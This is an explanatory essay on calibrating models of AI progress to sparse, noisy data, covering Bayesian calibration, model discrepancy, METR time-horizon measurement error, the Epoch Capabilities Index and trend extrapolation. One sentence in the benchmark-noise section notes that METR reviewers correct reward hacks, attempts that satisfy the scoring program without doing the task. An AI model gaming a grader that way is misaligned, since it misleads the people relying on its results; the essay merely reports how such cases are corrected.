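# Calibrating models of AI progress to few and noisy data

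## Simulators, observations and the sources of forecast error

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence rest on a mathematical model, which is a formula or computer program that uses assumptions about computing power, research effort or demand to predict how AI capabilities, or the number of firms using AI, will change over time. The model contains unknown numbers, such as a growth rate or a ceiling. Forecasters calibrate the model by choosing values that make its output fit past records, such as benchmark scores and business surveys. The records for AI cover only a few years and the measurements are rough, so quite different values, and even quite different models, can fit them about equally well.

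Other fields have worked on the same problem for longer. Statisticians have studied the design and analysis of computer experiments since the 1980s, and most of them now use a calibration framework that Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) introduced in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* and tried on data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk. Climate scientists, engineers and epidemiologists have since adopted it. Applying it to models of AI progress is not yet established practice, but any forecaster who fits a model to data faces the questions it separates.

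### What goes into a simulator and what comes out

A simulator is a computer model that turns parameters and inputs into a prediction. *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) treats it as a mathematical function, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. For a forecast over time, the function can be written as η(t, θ), where t is the date and θ stands for all the unknown parameters. Some inputs are known or nearly known, such as how much computing power a company bought last year, and calibration concerns only the unknown ones.

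A small example from technology diffusion is the S-shaped logistic curve for the share of firms that use AI:

η(t, θ) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

The simulator computes a path of adoption from three parameters: the ceiling K, the growth rate r and the midpoint t₀, the year in which adoption reaches half its ceiling. With a ceiling of 80%, a growth rate of 0.8 a year and a midpoint in 2028, the curve gives adoption by about 13% of firms in 2026 and 67% in 2030.

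Simulators of AI progress have more components. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) accounts for the growth of computing power and research labour, the speed-up researchers get from AI, and the effort each further doubling of capability requires. It mainly forecasts how AI systems' ability to automate and accelerate research on AI software will change over time, with dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding. The group bases only some of the parameter values on data and describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment buys effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms), which determines which tasks AI can take over. Automation then raises economic output, and part of that output goes back into investment. Users set the parameters themselves on a website.

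### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibrating a simulator means learning its parameters from observations. In the conventional version, as O'Hagan describes it, the modeller varies the parameters until the output fits the data as closely as possible, then treats those values as true. The Bayesian version keeps a range of values, each with a probability, and carries that range into the forecast. The observations reduce the uncertainty about the parameters but do not remove it.

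Forecasters use "calibration" in a different sense. They call a person or a method well calibrated if stated probabilities agree with frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Both senses can appear in the same technical paper. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) uses "Bayesian model calibration" for fitting and "better-calibrated prediction intervals" for intervals that contain the outcome about as often as stated. Below, "forecast calibration" refers only to the agreement of probabilities with frequencies.

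A simulator can fit the data well and still misstate its uncertainty. For example, someone may fit a growth curve closely to eight benchmark results and report a range of dates that is far too narrow. O'Hagan's standard for validation also requires the uncertainty around the estimate to be neither too large nor too small when compared with real observations.

### From the simulator to the observation

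Three quantities need separate names. There is the value that somebody measured, z. There is the true quantity, y, which nobody sees directly. And there is the simulator's output at its best parameter values, η(t, θ). Volodina and Challenor (2021), in *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility*, link them in two steps, which in the present notation read:

z = y + ε

y = η(t, θ) + δ(t)

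Here ε is the observation error, the difference between the measured value and the truth. The other new term, δ(t), is the model discrepancy: the difference between reality and the simulator when the simulator runs at its best parameter values. Putting the two lines together gives the central equation:

z = η(t, θ) + δ(t) + ε

Its terms need a common unit. For AI capability, a convenient one comes from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes such measurements, and the AI Futures Project builds its forecast on them. Horizons have grown by multiplication, so the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes is easier to work with. A horizon of 320 minutes becomes 8.32. One unit is one doubling, steady exponential growth becomes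 a straight line, and an error of 0.32 in either direction means the horizon is off by a factor of about 1.25.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model's true horizon is 400 minutes, or 8.64 on a log2 scale. A benchmark puts it at 320 minutes (8.32), so the observation error is −0.32. The simulator at its best parameter values gives 256 minutes (8.00), so the discrepancy is +0.64. Adding both terms to the simulator's output gives the observed value, 8.00 + 0.64 − 0.32 = 8.32. The forecaster sees only the 8.32 and the 8.00. The gap between them is 0.32, half the simulator's actual error, because the observation error cancels half of the discrepancy.

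The word "best" in the definition of δ is ambiguous. For a physical constant, such as the permeability of a block of rock, the best value is the value in nature. A parameter for "research taste" or for the difficulty of the next doubling may have no counterpart outside the program, and then the best value can only mean the one that makes the simulator most useful. The discrepancy δ is then just as loosely defined. The MUCM toolkit's *Discussion* of the subject, part of an online guide to uncertainty in complex models, denies that δ has a "true" value at all and treats it as a simple statistical stand-in for a very complicated difference.

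The same guide attributes that difference to features that the modeller left out for simplicity, features that nobody knew to include, mismatches of scale and uncertain outside influences. For example, the AI Futures Model assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, which may not be true. GATE leaves out the availability and quality of data and reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension. Changing a model's parameter values cannot add a mechanism that the model lacks.

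The guide also counts approximations in solving the simulator's equations as a source of discrepancy. This solver error is worth considering separately because a programmer can reduce it with a finer calculation, without any new knowledge about AI.

### Replacing a slow simulator with an emulator

Calibration requires the simulator's output at many parameter values. O'Hagan calculates that a million runs of a simulator take 11.5 days if each run takes one second, and a single run of a large climate or engineering model takes hours. Statisticians therefore run the simulator a limited number of times and fit a fast statistical approximation, called an emulator, to the results. The emulator also provides a measure of its uncertainty at parameter values that have not been run. It is usually a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves.

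Write m for the emulator's prediction and e for the emulator error, the difference between the simulator's true output and that prediction. Then η = m + e, and the central equation becomes:

z = m + e + δ + ε

Suppose the emulator in the example predicts 240 minutes, or 7.91, where the simulator would have given 8.00. The emulator error is +0.09, and the gap between prediction and observation is now 0.41, the sum of three components (0.09 + 0.64 − 0.32). These three components and the uncertainty about the parameters correspond to the four sources of error that *Elastic Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Model Calibration* (2026) lists for any comparison of a computer model with measurements.

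The MUCM toolkit's *Thread Variant* on linking models to reality points out that a fast simulator needs no emulator. In such cases, including the logistic curve above, e drops out of the equation but the discrepancy remains.

### What reduces each error

More simulator runs reduce e, and only computing time limits the number of runs. In O'Hagan's one-input example, an emulator built from three runs estimated the average output with a standard deviation of 0.051. Random sampling without an emulator would have needed about 500 runs to do as well. With thirteen runs, the emulator's estimate was within 0.0004 of the true average. Extra runs require no real-world observations, but they don't make the simulator match the real world any better.

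Better measurement reduces ε. For a time horizon, that means more test tasks, more attempts per task and better estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks.

Only better knowledge of the real system reduces δ. A modeller can add the missing mechanism to the simulator, or learn from past misfits how the simulator tends to err and correct its output. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method corrects the output, but O'Hagan thought the greater long-term value lay in showing developers where to improve the simulator. Both approaches need evidence, and according to the MUCM toolkit, it may not be possible to estimate δ statistically when observations are few. The modeller must then rely on expert judgement about the simulator's faults.

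How much a forecast improves depends on which of these errors is reduced. If the errors are independent, their variances add. With standard deviations of 0.1 for the emulator error e, 0.5 for the discrepancy δ and 0.3 for the observation error ε (again invented), the total standard deviation is √(0.01 + 0.25 + 0.09), or 0.59, which is a factor of about 1.5 in the horizon. A perfect emulator would lower the total only to 0.58, while halving the discrepancy would lower it to 0.40.

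Nobody knows how large δ is for real AI simulators. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later, and the group attributes more of its change of view to the new modelling than to new data. This is a difference between two simulators, not between a simulator and reality, but it suggests that the choice of model structure can affect a forecast more than a good deal of new data.

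### Prior, posterior and what data can pin down

Uncertainty about the parameters θ also widens the forecast, although θ is not an error term. Bayesian calibration starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns before the data are used. It multiplies the prior probability of each parameter value by the probability of the observed data given that value, then rescales the results to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution after the data are used.

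Suppose a forecaster's prior for the growth of the time horizon is two doublings a year, with a standard deviation of one, and the data alone give an estimate of three doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the weight of each is proportional to one over its variance, so the data count four times as much as the prior and the posterior mean is 2.8. If noise doubles the standard deviation of the data to one, the prior and the data count equally and the posterior mean is 2.5. The prior therefore usually matters when records are short. Collins and colleagues likewise note that the prior for the size of the observation error can be influential when there are few observations.

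More data usually narrow the posterior, but only for quantities that are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the given kind would determine them. In a simulator where the time horizon doubles k times for each doubling of effective compute, and effective compute doubles g times a year, a record of time horizons can determine only the product kg. If the horizon doubles three times a year, k = 0.5 with g = 6 fits exactly as well as k = 0.75 with g = 4, and no number of further horizon measurements at the same growth rates would distinguish the two pairs. Their forecasts differ if the growth of effective compute slows. If it falls by two doublings a year, the horizon doubles twice a year under the first pair and 1.5 times a year under the second. A different kind of data, such as direct estimates of effective compute, would distinguish the pairs.

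The discrepancy makes this worse, because a smooth δ(t) can imitate a change in a parameter. If the observed horizons rise faster than the simulator's output, the growth rate may be too low, or the simulator may lack a mechanism. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that fitting without δ forces a wrong model onto the data and often biases the parameters. But when δ is included, its prior can keep influencing the posterior for θ no matter how much data arrives, according to Collins and colleagues.

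### Why AI is a hard case

The equation was built for experiments that scientists can repeat at many settings. AI has only one short history, so modelers must estimate the parameters, the discrepancy and the size of the observation error together from a few years of benchmark results.

These results are also not independent evidence. The basic calibration model, as Collins and colleagues write it, treats observation errors as independent draws from one normal distribution. But benchmark scores come from testing AI models on the same tasks. If the human completion time for one long task is wrong, the error affects the score of every model that the task helps to rank, and adding more models does not average it out. Statisticians can allow for shared errors, but they have to know or assume how strongly the errors are correlated.

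Forecasts of AI also have to extrapolate. In a simple worked example, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that including a discrepancy term δ made predictions correct within the range of the data, but recovered the true parameter values only when the priors on δ were realistic. Correct predictions within that range are enough for an engineer who wants to know how a component behaves between two tested temperatures. They are not enough for a forecast of AI, which always concerns a date after the last observation and usually a level of capability that no system has reached. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that benchmark trends sometimes break. Beyond the data, the forecast depends on the parameters and on an assumption about how δ will continue, and the data constrain both only indirectly.

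## How noisy the benchmark data are

Forecasters fit their simulators to time horizons, which are estimates. METR estimates an AI model's time horizon by having it attempt a suite of tasks, fitting a curve to the passes and failures, and reading the horizon off the curve. Each step introduces errors, all of which are included in ε, the observation error. For the strongest AI models, defensible changes to the method can change the estimate by a factor of about two.

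### From task attempts to a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, METR's suite for most of 2026, has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks take people from a second to more than 20 hours, and most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there are none.

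The AI model then tries each task, usually six or eight times, with tools and limits on time and text. According to METR's web page tracking the measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also look for and correct the scores of reward hacks, which are attempts that satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

METR assumes that the chance of success p falls with task length t along a logistic curve:

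p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The curve has two unknowns for each AI model: h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β, which sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitting program picks the values that maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

Here S is the observed success rate on a task, and the task's weight w is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

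Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes with a slope β of 0.6 and 154 minutes with a slope of 0.9. Since both horizons are calculated from h and β, a forecaster who enters them as separate observations counts much of the evidence twice.

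METR estimates the uncertainty in a model's horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap. It randomly draws task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each sample. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR at first reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval extends 1.4 doublings below the estimate and 2.1 above it. For earlier AI models, the intervals extended about one doubling each way.

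More attempts at the same tasks would not make the estimate of a model's time horizon much more precise. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Another attempt would therefore add almost no information for two-thirds of these tasks. Precision depends mainly on how many different tasks the suite has with lengths near the model's horizon.

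### The choice of curve and of tasks

In a March 2026 note, prompted by a mistake in its fitting program, METR tested how much its results depend on its modelling choices. Until 3 March, the program had included a regularization term, a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of older models.

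The slope matters because AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9, the curve predicts failure on 0.3% of attempts at a one-minute task. With a slope of 0.6, it predicts 1.9%. A few failures on easy tasks are enough to pull the fit towards the smaller slope, and the shallower curve then tends to cross 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, the top performer at the time, by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

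METR also fitted the data in eleven other ways. One gave all AI models the same slope, another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and several assumed no particular curve. For Opus 4.6, the time horizons estimated by the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. METR then left out one task family at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. The method with a common slope did best, but several quite different curves came next and performed about equally well, so the data do not determine the curve's shape.

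METR judges that the choice of tasks has an even larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public. Leaving those tasks out changes most 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a difference of about 0.7 of a doubling. Almost all of that difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five optimisation-focused tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised them.

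The bootstrap allows for accidents of this kind because it resamples tasks. There is also some evidence that its intervals are wide enough. When METR (2026) moved to the 1.1 suite, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured before, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. This is a fairly weak test because the two suites share many tasks.

### Noise in the human times

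The bootstrap treats the length of each task as exact. In the March note, METR estimated the error in these lengths by comparing the times of different people on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with times that people later achieved. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

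Random errors of this size bias estimates of an AI model's time horizon. METR overestimated a disproportionate share of the longest recorded task lengths, so a model that passes those tasks gets too much credit and its 50% horizon comes out too long. The 80% horizon tends to come out too short because it is more sensitive to long tasks recorded as short.

A crude check is to cap all task lengths at eight hours. Recent 50% horizons then fall by 10–15%, though some stay above eight hours, which suggests that a few wildly overestimated tasks are not responsible for the long horizons. METR's other check, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), makes the data noisier on purpose and works backwards from what happens. It needs an estimate of the existing noise. METR took the errors to be multiplicative, with a standard deviation in the natural logarithm of 1.05 for a researcher's estimate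 and 0.78/√n for the mean of n human times. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Add a further dose λ of the same noise to the task lengths, where λ = 1 means as much noise variance again as the data already contain. METR made 200 noisy copies of the data at each dose.
2. Refit the success curve to every copy and divide the new horizon by the original one.
3. Fit the curve exp(bλ) to these ratios, which gives b, the rate at which noise inflates the horizon.
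4. Extend the curve backwards to λ = −1, the point at which no noise would remain, and multiply the original horizon by exp(−b).

The correction reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that one extra dose of noise multiplies the horizon by about 1.6 on average.

The last step is an extrapolation, because nobody can observe the data with less noise than they have. Results also varied widely between copies: with about as much added noise as METR believes is already there, the middle 95% ran from no change to an increase of 150%. METR concludes that the true correction for the strongest AI models could be anything from zero to 60%. In the method's favour, it brings the different curves closer together. The common-slope curve started with a lower horizon, which SIMEX reduces by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The Weibull curve, which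 METR borrowed from survival analysis, gives 6 hours 49 minutes after correction.

Combining the standard curve, private tasks only and the SIMEX correction for noise gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. None of these choices is unreasonable. METR notes that its alternatives generally stay within the published intervals, which are very wide. But they mostly lower the recent 50% horizons, so the headline figures seem more likely to be too high than too low. The SIMEX correction made little difference to any AI model before Opus 4.5. If the correction is right, the headline figures exaggerate recent growth as well as the current level.

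### Errors that AI models share

METR tests every AI model on the same tasks and uses the same recorded task lengths, so the errors in the models' time horizons are correlated. Twenty horizons therefore provide much less information than twenty independent measurements would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each log2 horizon has an error with two parts, one common to all AI models and one of its own, each with a standard deviation of 0.35. The total standard deviation is then about 0.5, which matches an interval of a factor of two each way, and the correlation between any two errors is 0.5. If the errors were independent, the average of twenty would have a standard deviation of 0.11. In fact only the individual part averages out and the common part stays, so the figure is 0.36. For n measurements with correlation ρ, the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative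 about the common level is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 20 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 1.9. Testing a thousand AI models on the same tasks would raise it only to 2.

The correlation makes comparisons between AI models more precise, because the shared error cancels when one horizon is subtracted from another. In the example, the difference between two log2 horizons has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.7 if the errors were independent. METR likewise reports that, in its own data, the error bars on relative comparisons are somewhat smaller than those on the horizons themselves. Some conventions matter little for the same reason. For example, averaging human times with the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean would lengthen tasks by about 25% on average. If the change were the same at every length, all horizons would rise by the same factor and the growth rate would stay the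 same.

The error may vary with task length, however. An AI model's estimated horizon depends mostly on tasks near that length, so estimates for weak and strong models depend largely on different parts of the suite. Their errors should therefore be less correlated than those for two models at the same level. METR also lacks human times for most of its longer tasks. The lengths in its original suite spanned a factor of about 10,000, and METR argues that even an error correlated with length would hardly change the long-run doubling time. But Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that a systematic error in the lengths of the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If METR overestimated those lengths by a factor of 1.5, the newest horizons would be too high by up to 0.6 of a doubling.

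### Near the edge of the task suite

When an AI model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate its 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The 1.1 suite has no task over 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the curve at long task lengths, and the estimate depends on results from shorter tasks. This is why changing the results on tasks under 15 minutes could shift the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by three hours. The same change made no substantial difference for any other AI model.

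In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite. The latest points in a capability record therefore tend to have the largest errors, and they also have the most influence on whether a trend seems to speed up or slow down.

Adding longer tasks extends the range a benchmark can measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to a second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can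 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that puts the current horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The percentages from the March note are for the old suite, so a forecaster should not apply them to the new horizons. But human times for week-long tasks are still expensive to collect, and if METR has to rely on estimates instead, it will be using the noisier of its two methods for measuring a task.

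### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids human task times altogether. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale by using AI models that have taken several of them, much as an examiner could compare two tests through the students who sat both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method on 179 AI models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The expected score of AI model m on benchmark b is:

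score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The effect of a scoring error depends on the benchmark's slope and the distance from its midpoint. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Near the midpoint, an error of five percentage points corresponds to 2.5 index points on WeirdML and about one on ARC-AGI. Far above it, neither benchmark distinguishes well between AI models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At that level, the curve predicts a score of 99.8% on ARC-AGI, and one index point changes the score by only 0.05 percentage points. The estimate then depends on the hardest benchmarks, which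 are often new. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks because few AI models have done well on them yet. This would raise the estimated capability of every AI model that does well on them.

The formula also reduces capability to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image-based geography benchmark, while Gemini models showed the reverse. Adding another coding benchmark would therefore tend to move all Claude models' scores in the same direction. Even splitting a benchmark arbitrarily in half would roughly double its weight.

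*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, November 2026) introduced a version of the ECI with better-justified uncertainty estimates. This version fits all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, and gives each AI model a 90% interval. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretching them all while shrinking the slopes to match, leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

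These two anchors therefore have no stated uncertainty, and any errors in their estimates carry over to the other models' scores. If the gap between the anchors' raw capabilities were 5% smaller than estimated, with the other models' raw capabilities unchanged, a model at 174 would move up by about 2.3 points, and every other model above 150 would rise too.

Perfect scores are a separate problem because the beta distribution that Epoch uses for the noise cannot produce a score of exactly 100%. The program therefore replaces 100% with 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) pointed out that the results depend on this rule. The likelihood uses the score s through log(s/(1 − s)), which is 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%, so the replacement value affects how much a perfect score raises the estimated capability.

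*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection: modelling assumptions determine the spacing of the index, as they do for IQ, so an increase of 15 points need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. This complicates the search for acceleration, which ordinary noise already makes difficult. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it falsely reported acceleration 38% of the time on average.

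The index is also an imperfect substitute for the time horizon. Ho and colleagues' capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a forecaster who converts index points into hours has to add the error of that conversion. The two measures are not fully independent checks on each other, because both come from testing many of the same AI models on partly similar skills.

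### What to pass on to a fit

Most forecasts treat each AI model's published horizon as a point with an error bar. This leaves out the correlations between different models' errors, because METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model. Making the bars symmetrical also loses the lopsided shape of the errors. A fit needs the joint distribution of all the errors, which gives the probability of each combination of them.

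METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so a forecaster could approximate the joint distribution of the AI models' horizons, including its skew, by refitting all the models in, say, a thousand rounds. Each round would use the same randomly drawn set of task families for every model, one plausible set of true task lengths given the recorded times, and one of the success curves that did well in METR's comparison. Simply adding noise to the recorded lengths would be wrong, since SIMEX shows that this inflates the long horizons further. Each round would produce one list of log2 horizons, and the thousand lists together would represent the joint distribution. This would extend METR's method, and the March note leaves one part of the extension, a Bayesian treatment of the task lengths, to future work.

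If the errors are close to normal, a covariance matrix Σ can summarise the lists. Its diagonal holds the variance of each AI model's error and the other entries hold what each pair shares. With z, η and δ now standing for lists of values, one per AI model, the log-likelihood in the calibration becomes, up to a constant:

−½ (z − η − δ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − η − δ)

Assuming independent errors sets every off-diagonal entry of the error covariance matrix to zero, so the fit treats twenty AI models as twenty separate pieces of evidence. Epoch's Bayesian fit for the ECI already produces joint draws of all the capabilities. A forecaster should use those draws, because the 90% intervals don't show how the errors are correlated.

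If an AI model's time horizon is longer than the old suite can measure, the suite gives no usable central estimate of it. The result can still be used in the fit as an uncertain lower bound, since the horizon is probably above 16 hours.

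## Extrapolating a fitted capability trend

The simplest simulator of AI progress is a curve fitted to capability against date. If the log2 horizon follows a straight line, then η(t, θ) = a + bt, and the only parameters are the level a and the growth rate b, in doublings a year. The line can be evaluated instantly, so it needs no emulator. Its main assumption, that growth will continue at the rate of the past few years, is easy to see. A simulator with separate terms for compute, research labour and automation has too many parameters to estimate from a short record.

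A trend is also easy to check, because a forecaster can hide the last few years of a record, fit the line to the rest and compare the forecast with what happened. Expert opinion is much harder to assess. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

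Adding a causal variable to a trend does not always improve the forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared time trends with experience curves, which predict a technology's cost from the total amount produced so far. When one method made a large error, the other usually made an error of the same sign and similar size. This would be expected if production grew at a steady rate, because the two methods would then give nearly the same forecast. They would diverge only if that rate changed. Likewise, AI forecasts based on compute would diverge from a time trend only if the growth rate of compute changed.

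### METR's line and its slope

METR fits its trend in two stages. It first estimates a 50% horizon h for each AI model from the model's passes and failures. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by ordinary least squares:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. The line was fitted to 12 frontier models from 2019 to early 2025, from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

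Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because errors that the models share shift the whole line but hardly change its slope. Even if all horizons were ten times too long, the line would be only 3.3 doublings too high, and the true horizon would reach any given threshold about 1.9 years later than forecast. The extrapolated trend reaches a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

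*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that a log-linear trend follows almost automatically once METR assumes a logistic success curve and adds only models likely to push the frontier. But the logistic fit does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The logistic curve makes a log scale natural, but it does not make time horizons grow steadily with release date, so the steady growth is an empirical finding.

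How fast the growth is depends on where the record starts and which tasks it uses. In January 2026, METR compared its original suite with the larger 1.1 suite:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, 1.1 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, with original estimates for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
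| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks made the recent trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. The starting year of the fitted trend has an even larger effect. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the 1.1 suite, about five doublings short of a working month. Horizons would reach a working month in mid-2028 at the rate since 2019, in autumn 2027 at the rate since 2023, and in early 2027 at the rate since 2024.

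These figures predate the March correction to METR's fitting program. The largest cut to a horizon that METR (2026) reported was 20%. Over two years of growth, a cut of that size to the newest horizons would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 139. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, refitted the line in October with models released up to April 2026 and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with an interval from 102 to 154, which is growth by a factor of 7.1 a year. A different benchmark can give a very different rate. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024.

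We can check these rates against Claude Opus 4.6, released ten months after o3. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the 207-day rate predicts 4.9 hours for the later model, and the 143-day rate predicts 7.7 hours. METR's headline figure was 12 hours, which is closer to the faster trend's prediction, but its alternative methods brought that figure as low as 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the slower trend's prediction. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. A new measurement can easily distinguish between two trends only if its uncertainty is smaller than the difference between their forecasts.

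### How fast forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond derived the error to expect from this kind of extrapolation. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n(t), which has variance K². The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. Two things then go wrong. The shocks of the next τ years add up, which contributes τK² to the error variance. The estimate of the drift is also slightly off, with variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, which contributes τ²K²/m. The total is:

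error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead from five past changes, each part equals 5K² and the total is 10K², assuming the forecaster knows K. If the forecaster must also estimate K from the same five changes, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for m = 5, so the total becomes 20. The factor is close to 1 for long records but infinite for three changes.

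To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from every possible past date in the records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They fitted the previous five changes each time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with τ as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that shocks in neighbouring years tend to have the same sign. For m = 5 and τ = 5, this assumption brings the total to about 40. Errors fell as m, the number of changes fitted, rose from 4 to 16.

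This is good evidence that simple trends can give useful forecasts with well-calibrated error bars, even though some of the 53 trends broke. However, the test was somewhat too easy, because it excluded technologies that a forecaster at the time would not have known to drop. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose.

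Nobody has run a comparable test on a large set of AI capability records, so the size of K for time horizons is a guess. If we estimate K at half a doubling, the forecast five years ahead has a standard deviation of √40 × 0.5, or 3.2 doublings, which is a factor of about nine in the horizon. At the growth rate that Malo and colleagues found, 3.2 doublings take only about 13 months. Because growth is this fast, a large error in the forecast horizon means a fairly small error in the date at which a given horizon is reached.

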